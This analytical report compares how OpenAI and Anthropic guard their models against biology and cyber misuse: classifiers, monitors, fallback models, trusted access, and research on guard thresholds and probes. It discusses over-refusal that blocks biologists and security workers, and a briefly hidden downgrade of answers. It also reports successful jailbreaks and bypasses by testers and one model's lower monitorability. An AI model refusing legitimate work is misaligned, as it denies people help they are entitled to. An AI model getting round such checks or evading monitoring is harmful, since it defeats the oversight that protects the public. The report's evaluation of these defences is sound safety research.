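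In the API, OpenAI also had to choose between delaying a reply and risking that part of it would leak. For users it has already flagged, OpenAI may hold back the reply until the monitor clears it. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model writes and interrupt it if necessary, but some text may have reached the user by then. The longest waits therefore fall on people OpenAI has some reason to suspect, though these could include a wrongly flagged biologist.

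### Cybersecurity and trusted access

OpenAI later applied the design to cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a topic filter identifies cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then assigns the reply to a level in a separate taxonomy.

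The lowest level covers legitimate or educational security work that someone could plausibly misuse. High-risk dual-use work includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning, and vulnerability searches by an AI agent. The most serious level covers help with unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or data.

The rules for dual-use security work are looser than those for biology. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to be as helpful as possible on most of these topics and to withhold operational guidance only for certain forbidden actions. Defenders need to find and test the same flaws that attackers exploit, so a rule against all detailed help with dual-use work would have made the model nearly useless to defenders.

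With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also changed how it handled suspicious traffic. It had moved suspicious users of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to a less capable model. For GPT-5.4, it instead combined blocks on individual messages with measures against particular users. The message blocks applied to customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, unless they had joined the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. For customers whose data it does retain, OpenAI could monitor usage and act against malicious users afterwards. A security tester's request could therefore be blocked under one contract but not under another.

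OpenAI tightened the rules for ordinary users with its next model, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). The monitor also began restricting large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploits that combine several flaws. The company recognised that defenders have good uses for both, so it expanded Trusted Access for Cyber to let users who verify their identity do more of this work.

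A council of outside advisers told OpenAI that much authorised vulnerability research should remain available to everyone if it involves the user's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory environment and produces only defensive results. The council thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders. A monitor that reads only the conversation can't easily confirm who owns a system, so it may have trouble telling these cases apart. Trusted access bases part of the decision on the user's identity instead of the text, but the user gives up some privacy and has to wait for approval.

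The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration error in the version it was given.

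OpenAI reports that the final arrangement blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from other outside testing campaigns, which shows that it fixed the problems those testers had found. The result is weaker evidence that it would stop new attacks, particularly since one expert team had completely defeated an earlier version in less than a working day.

### The latest figures

The GPT-5 card repeats the 2025 recall and precision for the biology monitors, but the safeguards sections of the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards give no such figures for biology or cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 by itself followed the cyber rules in 0.978 of cases drawn from real traffic and 0.987 of synthetic cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases for both sets. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.5 biology tests in words, reporting that persistent experts could get forbidden material from the model, but that the monitor identified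 the most important jailbreaks and the final setup blocked the verified severe ones.

The safeguards sections of these four cards don't give the refusal rate in everyday use, which would be the most useful figure for biologists and security professionals. OpenAI would need to break it down by subject, because the rate among biologists could be much higher than a low average like Anthropic's 0.05%.

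GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. In a safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The comparison covers the model's own responses, so it does not measure how often the monitors block an acceptable reply.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High". According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version is limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws and does not create exploits. Before the release, OpenAI said a group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, with access through a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. At this level, security professionals outside these groups cannot use the model for whole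 categories of work, however accurate the monitor is.

Separately from its checks on users' requests, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. The same system card reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could also affect the checks on misuse if they still rely on the model's reasoning as heavily as FAR.AI found in 2025, but confirming that would need a separate test.

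### The July 2026 report on ChatGPT's biology replies

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026) notes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the Journal strongly implied these were real users, not testers, but did not fully explain how the queries came to light. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons.

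Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that biology and terrorism experts reviewed conversations and found some replies lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. The subjects included spreading pathogens, making a virus resistant to a vaccine, and producing a toxin. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify US law enforcement. A spokesperson said the company's safeguards had since become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions and evaluates every model before release. Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων* reports that the company says it informs the authorities only when it finds an imminent and credible threat to others.

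It is unclear which models wrote the replies, or whether the topic filter and reasoning monitor were active. ChatGPT agent had both from 17 July 2025. GPT-5 was released on 7 August with a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones, but OpenAI lists only the reasoning models as covered by the biology monitors. The replies could therefore have come from an older model, GPT-5's fast model, or a model with the full safeguards. The Hungarian news site Origo reports that the questions began after OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's capabilities that summer, but this is too vague to identify the model.

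A dangerous reply from a fully monitored model would mean that both the training and the monitors had failed, while one from an unmonitored model would show only that training was not enough, which the test scores had already indicated. The report also gives no failure rate, because it does not compare the dangerous replies with the number of similar requests that ChatGPT refused.

The published taxonomy may also cover poisons only partly, because its high-risk level covers self-replicating agents and poisons do not replicate. OpenAI tested novices on a toxin, so its full rules may well cover them, but the summary in the system card does not show where the limits are.

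According to Origo, the Journal also reported that OpenAI's managers were reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. By contrast, it reported that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude had hindered scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

An accurate reply does not necessarily enable a novice to do the work. In a note added to the GPT-5.4 card in March 2026, OpenAI discusses a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, while others also had leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers turned off. In the main test, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. Across tasks combined, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with the models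 (95% interval about 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial tested laboratory virology, so it offers little reassurance about poisons, and the interval around its result includes more than a doubling of success. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that GPT-5 had not reached the High level in biology after all, though it continues to treat its later, more capable models as High. If that conclusion is right, the monitors that wrongly blocked biologists on GPT-5 were designed for a more dangerous model.

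## Claude Fable 5: sending flagged requests to another model

OpenAI stopped moving suspicious users to a less capable model with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Anthropic adopted a similar measure for individual requests with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead.

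Sending flagged requests to a weaker fallback model makes false alarms less harmful, because legitimate users get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But a person with bad intentions may also get an answer after a check has flagged their request. How much harmful information that answer contains depends on the weaker model's knowledge and safeguards.

### What sets off a switch

Anthropic's launch post lists three areas that the new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The system card adds a fourth, the development of frontier AI models, which includes building the systems that train them.

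The cyber classifiers use the two-stage design from January 2026 and cover offensive work in general. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of weapons questions. For Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including ordinary ones.

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Someone who asks for a summary of an article about a software flaw could therefore set off the cyber check with text that someone else wrote.

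### What users and developers see

In Anthropic's own apps, the system reruns a flagged request on an Opus model in the same conversation, displays a notice and labels the reply with the model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may cause another flag, because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to the weaker Opus model themselves.

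Developers who use the API get a refusal by default, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". They can ask for a fallback to another model, but they have to do so in every call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that a retry button or similar feature may build its own request and omit the fallback setting. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal. When the fallback works, the reply starts later than usual because the user also waits for the declined attempt.

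People who use Claude through another company's product learn about a switch only if that company tells them. At launch, if a classifier blocked a streamed reply before any text appeared, the API sent no separate signal of the switch, so the developer had to check which model had answered. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a marker at the start of such replies. But for about an hour after a fallback, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, and these replies have no marker. The developer can still find the model's name in the reply's data.

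In a product that runs several agents at once, only the flagged agent switches models, so two models of different ability may contribute to one piece of work. Switching also complicates testing, because a score for Fable 5 might partly reflect Opus's replies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software records which model produced each reply.

### How a fallback changes the trade

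Suppose Fable 5's answer is worth V to a harmless user and does harm H if the user is malicious, and P is the probability that a particular exchange is harmful. Refusing is worthwhile when P·H is greater than (1 − P)·V, or equivalently when the odds of harm, P/(1 − P), are greater than V/H.

Now suppose that the fallback model provides a share a of the value and a share b of the harm. Switching models prevents (1 − b)·H and costs (1 − a)·V, so it is better than letting Fable 5 answer when the odds are above

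(V/H) · (1 − a)/(1 − b).

The figures in these examples are invented. If Opus 4.8 provides 80% of the value and 10% of the harm, the odds needed to justify a switch are only about 22% of those needed to justify a refusal, so the company should flag many more exchanges. For a hard virology problem, Opus might provide only 20% of the value with the same 10% of the harm. The required odds are then about 89% of those for a refusal, so having a fallback hardly strengthens the case for a broad check. If Opus provides 80% of the value but 95% of the harm, the required odds are four times those for a refusal, because switching prevents only 5% of the harm.

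The fallback also limits what better classifiers can achieve. If they catch a share r of harmful exchanges, the remaining harm is a fraction (1 − r) + r·b of what an unguarded Fable 5 would cause. With 99% recall and b at 10%, this is 10.9%, and Opus 4.8 accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Perfect recall would reduce it only to 10%. An outright refusal is safer when a request is very likely to be harmful. Opus 4.8 also has its own checks and can refuse after the switch.

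### What the weaker model can still do

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same cyber tasks, with Mythos 5's safeguards turned off. The gap varied greatly.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Stages of exploiting flaws in Chrome's code engine, average share reached | 78% | 40% |
| Producing a working exploit for flaws in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

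Falling back to Opus 4.8 only slightly hinders someone reproducing a known flaw, whether they are a defender or an attacker. The fallback mainly protects against exploit development, where Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8 on the Firefox flaws.

In the Chrome test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on the classifiers flagging an attempt before Fable 5 has done much useful work, and it could have done some in 27 turns. The early turns may have been mostly preparation, since Anthropic reports in the launch post that Fable 5 made no progress on its offensive tests when the classifiers blocked replies without a fallback. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

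Anthropic also built an automated attacker and gave it mostly simple hacking tasks. The attacker completed 5% of them using Fable 5 and 57% using Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. After a block, it could return to an earlier point or restart, but it apparently did not continue on the fallback model. In Anthropic's app, a blocked attacker would be passed to Opus 4.8, so the 5% measures how well the classifiers protect Fable 5's abilities, not how often an attacker would finish a task.

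A late block can also leave the user with some of Fable 5's output. In a streamed API reply with fallback, the text already shown stays and Opus 4.8 continues from it, so what leaks may go beyond what Opus 4.8 could have written alone.

One incident showed that switching a request to a weaker model can achieve little when that model has the same ability. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had obtained software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

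According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 and other less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In the formula, b is close to 1 here, so the switch prevents very little harm. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so programmers are sent to a less capable model more often because of a block on something that model can do anyway.

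### Why Anthropic set the checks so broadly

Anthropic justifies such blocks as part of what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so that someone who gets slightly past the checks reaches only this probably harmless material. Anthropic considers the Amazon result a minor bypass of this kind. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

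The margin is a reasonable defence if partial bypasses are common and complete ones are rare. Testing before launch partly supports this. Fable 5's private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak. But Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier method and got an exploit for a Firefox flaw from a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. This was one demanding task, not a universal jailbreak, but it was well outside the margin.

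In biology, Anthropic worried about well-resourced groups as well as novices. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also points out that medical work can look dangerous. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

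Anthropic also used broad checks so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It estimates that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until the launch, so the checks left them no worse off than before. But Fable 5 was nearly useless in their own field, while people in other professions had its full abilities.

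### How often the checks fired

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is the main published rate, but it is hard to compare with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's January system flagged, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had ten requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests, ten times the January figure. With longer sessions, the rate per request would be lower. The 5% also includes correct flags, and it is an average over users who mostly never ask about biology or hacking.

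In the API tests reported in Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, which seems to be an improvement. In Claude.ai, both refused 0.49%. The classifiers and model switching were active in Fable 5's tests, but a request that Opus 4.8 answered after a switch would presumably not count as a refusal.

Anthropic tells Fable users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity requests but gives no number. ALICE, a company that tested almost the same safeguards on Opus 4.8 before the launch, found that they blocked borderline dual-use work inconsistently. Besides losing the blocked work, security professionals also find it hard to know in advance which tasks they can use the model for.

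The 85% fall in biology fallbacks after the August update is also an average, so some groups of users may have seen little or no improvement. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained it. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a switch to another model, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. If professional researchers had accounted for 10 of every 100 fallbacks before the update and nothing changed for them, they would account for 10 of the 15 that remained.

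Anthropic's billing rules also give indirect evidence about false positives. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any reply appeared. By September, it charged for these requests if the classifier for biology, distillation or frontier AI development had fired, to make large-scale attacks more expensive. The help page describes these three categories as having the lowest false-positive rates, while the developer guide refers to low volumes of false positives. The two claims differ because a category with little traffic can have few false positives but a high rate. Cybersecurity blocks remained free, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

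The low figures for biology probably also depend on how a false positive is defined, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, blocks dual-use work on purpose and may not count those blocks as false positives. A drug designer whose request goes to Opus now pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

### The hidden check and the question of trust

The strongest public complaint in June was about a check that users could not see. Anthropic said in the original system card that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The software developer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model.

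A hidden downgrade can damage trust more than an open refusal. Someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best work, build on it and find the fault much later. Hidden downgrades also harm people whom the check never flags, because an AI researcher who gets poor advice about a training system cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or a safeguard interfered. An unmarked intervention can also invalidate the results of safety researchers who measure what a model can do.

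Secrecy has a purpose, because attackers who see a block know that a check has caught them and can try again with different wording. Anthropic made a related point about the instant feedback in its 2025 public challenge. An attacker who gets a plausible but weaker answer may not realise that anything has happened. But harmless users whom the check flags by mistake may not realise it either, and they probably far outnumber the attackers.

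Anthropic's case for a visible fallback is stronger. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a much better experience than a refusal, and a user who sees the label can decide whether the answer is good enough. A user who prefers an open refusal can turn off automatic switching. This reply seems sufficient for Anthropic's own apps, but it is less convincing for other companies' products, where the developer decides whether to show the label, and for long tasks in which a single agent switches models. OpenAI's safe completion has a similar problem, because no label shows that detail was left out.

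Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction on AI development. Making the restriction visible doesn't settle whether it should exist. Anthropic says it is concerned that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors, and its terms of service already forbade them to use Claude for this purpose. Anthropic says the classifier is narrow and should not affect most AI research. It acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can set off the classifier but has not published how often this happens.

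### The hantavirus case

In the best-known complaint from biology, Claude reportedly hindered work on hantavirus by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Origo, they were trying to work with information about a pathogen, but Origo does not specify which model or safeguard was involved.

The dates suggest that the researchers were probably using an earlier Claude model, not Fable 5. Epidemiologists were boarding the affected cruise ship, the MV Hondius, by 6 May, as Stobbe reports in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (2026). The CDC's *Transcript* (2026) of a briefing on 24 June records that the agency ended its response that week. In those seven weeks, Fable 5 was available to the public only from 9 to 12 June. If the researchers were using an earlier model, either its own training to refuse or Anthropic's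 older, narrower weapons checks stopped them, not Fable 5's broad biology classifier.

This is an inference, since the researchers could have tried Fable 5 during those four days. If they were using an earlier model, the case is evidence about the harm refusals cause, but not much evidence about fallbacks. It also suggests that a narrow check can obstruct public-health work at a bad moment. How often this happens is unknown, because there is no count of the researchers' requests or of how many Claude answered.

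### Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic has since changed which subjects lead to a switch and which model takes over. It kept additional biology safeguards on Fable 5.1. The newer Opus models have checks that depend on how capable each model is in each field, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
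|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, for most biology and chemistry | Hidden limits, soon replaced by Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model in the apps; refusal by default on the API |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No check | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |

The fallback model depends on the field because the risks differ. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biology projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to. Anthropic considers Opus 5 too capable in offensive security, so flagged requests in that field go to Opus 4.8, whether they were sent to Opus 5 or a Fable model.

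The checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are much narrower for programmers than Fable 5's were at launch. Users can scan source code for vulnerabilities, sort security problems by urgency and write secure code. Building exploits, scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) may still cause a switch to another model. Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A virologist who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 can therefore find that some questions are now sent back to Opus 5, which used to answer them directly.

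Anthropic has announced a further model in the series, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. These scores are more useful to customers than an unguarded model's because they should include what users lose to blocks and fallbacks on the tested tasks.

The remaining way for professionals to reduce switches is to get verified. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for cyber defenders. The cyber programme covers Opus 4.8 and, for organisations already using Opus 4.8 through it, Opus 5. It does not yet cover Opus 5.5, so a verified penetration tester who wants fewer interruptions has to use an older model.

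## Research tests of cheap first checks

Anthropic and OpenAI publish mostly summary figures for their guard checks, so it is hard to tell how much a strong check adds to one that uses little computing, or how well a threshold suits different users. Several 2026 research papers report their test data, thresholds and error rates in more detail. In these tests, a second check saved computing more reliably than it improved accuracy, and thresholds chosen on one kind of traffic often failed on another.

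### A fast classifier and a slower judge

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can act as a guard check in two modes. The fast mode processes a request once and returns the probability that it is harmful, in about 8 milliseconds. The slower mode writes out a verdict. A cascade of the two runs the fast mode on every request and the slower mode only when the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

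The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Both kinds were worded like jailbreaks. The fast check ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.966. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.)

| Check | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
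| Fast check, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Judge alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |

The cascade sends requests scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 to the judge. Outside that band, it flags requests at a threshold of 0.2, according to a note on a smaller follow-up test. This explains how its recall can exceed the 88.9% that the fast check catches at a threshold of 0.3, which would be the limit if every request scoring below 0.3 passed. The design is hard to justify, because a request scoring 0.25 is flagged outright while a more suspicious one scoring 0.35 goes to the judge and may be released.

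The fair comparison for the cascade is therefore the fast check at a threshold of 0.2. The judge examined about 750 requests, or 34% of the total. It released about 3 of the 34 harmless requests that the fast check had wrongly flagged, but also about 22 harmful ones that the fast check had caught. If the cascade had let through every request scoring below 0.3, the same verdicts would have given a recall of about 87.8% and a false-positive rate of about 5.3%. Most of the apparent gain in recall over the first row of the table thus comes from the lower threshold, not the judge.

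Mayoral-Vilches also reran all three arrangements on the same 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests. The judge alone caught 289 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones. The cascade did slightly worse on both counts, catching 279 and wrongly flagging 32. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the cascade's value on this task is its lower cost.

If a share p of requests goes to the judge, the cascade costs p + c₁/c₂ times as much as using the judge for everything, where c₁ is the cost of a fast check and c₂ the cost of a judgment. In two of the paper's other tests, the fast check cost 6% and 10% as much as the judge. A cascade that escalates 34% of requests would then cost 40% to 44% as much as the judge alone. The saving would probably be larger in real use, because about 90% of the test requests were harmful and at most 6.7% of the harmless ones scored high enough to reach the judge.

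### When a second check improves accuracy

A second check can make the result worse if it is less accurate than the first. Mayoral-Vilches also tested whether the model could recognise a refusal in its own replies. The fast check was right 96.5% of the time and the judge about 77%. Combining them in a cascade gave 82.3%, which was worse than using the fast check alone.

The judge receives only the cases the fast check is unsure about, which are the hardest, so its accuracy on easy replies doesn't matter. On 600 replies from another model, the fast check was right 94.8% of the time overall and 99.6% of the time when its score was outside the uncertain 0.3–0.7 band. About 15% of the scores fell inside the band, so the fast check must have been right on about two-thirds of those. A judge that is right more often than that on the same replies would improve the cascade.

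The cascade did better than either check alone at finding security flaws in computer code, a task where the fast check and the judge tended to be wrong about different cases. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on flawed code and on sound code) was 84.1% for the fast check, 88.8% for the judge, and 90.2% for the cascade, which sent 36% of the cases to the judge.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern with an activation probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models. When the probe was uncertain, their cascade sent the request to a Gemini model prompted to detect cyberattacks. The error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sending more increased it. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is large enough to be convincing.

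The probe and Flash had different weaknesses:

| Test requests | Probe's error rate | Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Single questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful requests missed** | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
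| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash was much better at detecting disguised requests, but it wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless security questions. Sending uncertain requests to Flash might therefore catch more attacks without helping the security professionals whom the probe flags by mistake, and we can't tell from the overall error whether this happens. Kramár and colleagues also caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the checks.

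An operator can also get a second verdict by running the same judge again. In the WildJailbreak test, two runs of Mayoral-Vilches's judge caught 290 and 289 of the same 300 harmful requests. The individual verdicts may have varied more than the totals, but a majority vote over several such runs would probably change little. This fits the small gain from voting in *Mind the Gap*. An operator can cheaply test whether repetition helps by running a check twice on a sample of past traffic and counting the verdicts that change.

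### Who a threshold favours

To set a threshold, an operator has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues made this decision explicit by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false flags on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, that ordinary users should almost never be flagged, and that occasional false flags on security questions are acceptable.

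These weights put more of the burden on security professionals. The probe wrongly flagged single security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Part of the difference is unavoidable, but an operator who cared more about these professionals could weight their questions more heavily and accept more missed attacks. Publishing the weights would let users see that choice, which they can't see from a single refusal rate.

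Prompt length also affects how well a threshold works. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of it harmless code. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that gave some tokens more weight than others still missed 88%.

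Using the highest score of any token avoids the dilution but causes more false flags. With this change, the weighted probe caught every attack in the long prompts but wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Each additional token is another chance for a false flag. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false flag would be 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000, or about 59%, for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

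As a compromise, the probe in the table computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Training a probe on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive. Either way, an operator needs to test the threshold on prompts of the lengths that users send.

### Harmless requests on dangerous subjects

The training data for Google's probes included harmless security questions. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes trained without such questions. He trained one probe on each of five open language models, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca collection. He set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

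The probes seemed excellent on familiar kinds of data. They separated new AdvBench requests from harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from the XSTest benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999. They also wrongly flagged few of the XSTest questions.

Schwarz then tested the same probes, with unchanged thresholds, on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same subject and a similar form, but one was for harmful help and the other was for help with legitimate work. For example, one might be for help spreading a malicious program and the other for help analysing it after an attack. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for one version of Llama, Meta's open model, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

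The XSTest results did not predict this because that benchmark covers a different kind of harmless request. A question about how to "kill" a computer process contains an alarming word but has nothing to do with violence, whereas a request to analyse a malicious program does involve a dangerous subject. A probe trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca can do well by recognising dangerous subjects, which is enough to clear the first request but not the second. This matters for biologists and security professionals, whose requests are often about dangerous subjects.

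The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But a single threshold has to work across all pairs. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 in one pair, and 5 and 3 in another. The ranking within each pair is correct, yet any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 5 also blocks the harmless one that scored 7. AUROC, which compares requests across pairs, fell to between 0.70 and 0.86.

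Even with new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others, the average error was 23% to 33%, counting missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones equally. Other kinds of classifiers trained on the same data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on labelled pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it, which suggests that much of the problem was in the training data.

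The results probably exaggerate the risk for a carefully built production probe. Schwarz trained his probes on only 200 requests, and language models wrote the pairs, which he then reviewed by hand. Two of the five probes also did not meet all his criteria for this kind of failure. Google's probe had a false-positive rate of 6.7% on harmless security questions, but these were probably easier because they were not matched one for one with harmful requests. Developers should include legitimate requests about dangerous subjects when training a check and setting its threshold, and report the false-positive rate on those requests separately.

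A threshold can also be too high for new data. Mayoral-Vilches tested the fast check on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The check almost always scored an injection above a harmless text (AUROC 0.998), but at the preset threshold of 0.5 it caught only 21 of 165 injections and flagged none of the 70 harmless texts. A lower threshold could have caught more injections with few false alarms.

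In another test, agents carried out tasks in simulated workplaces. With the same threshold of 0.5, the fast check reduced successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but the agents completed only 13 of 32 harmless tasks, compared with 23 without the check. With the slower judge, 2 attacks succeeded and the agents completed 22 harmless tasks. The same threshold can therefore give different results in different uses, even with the same model, so an operator has to choose it separately for each use.

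### How many refusals the guard causes

Testing a complete system can also mislead an operator about how well the guard check works. If the check misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse it, and the result counts as a success either way. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated guard blocks from the model's own refusals. A guard block replaces the model's reply with a fixed message, so the researchers could count those messages exactly and use a language model to identify the remaining refusals.

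In one test, researchers put an open guard model called WildGuard in front of two open AI models and sent each system sets of 100 disguised harmful requests. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests per set, and the AI models refused another 34 to 44. The guard therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped.

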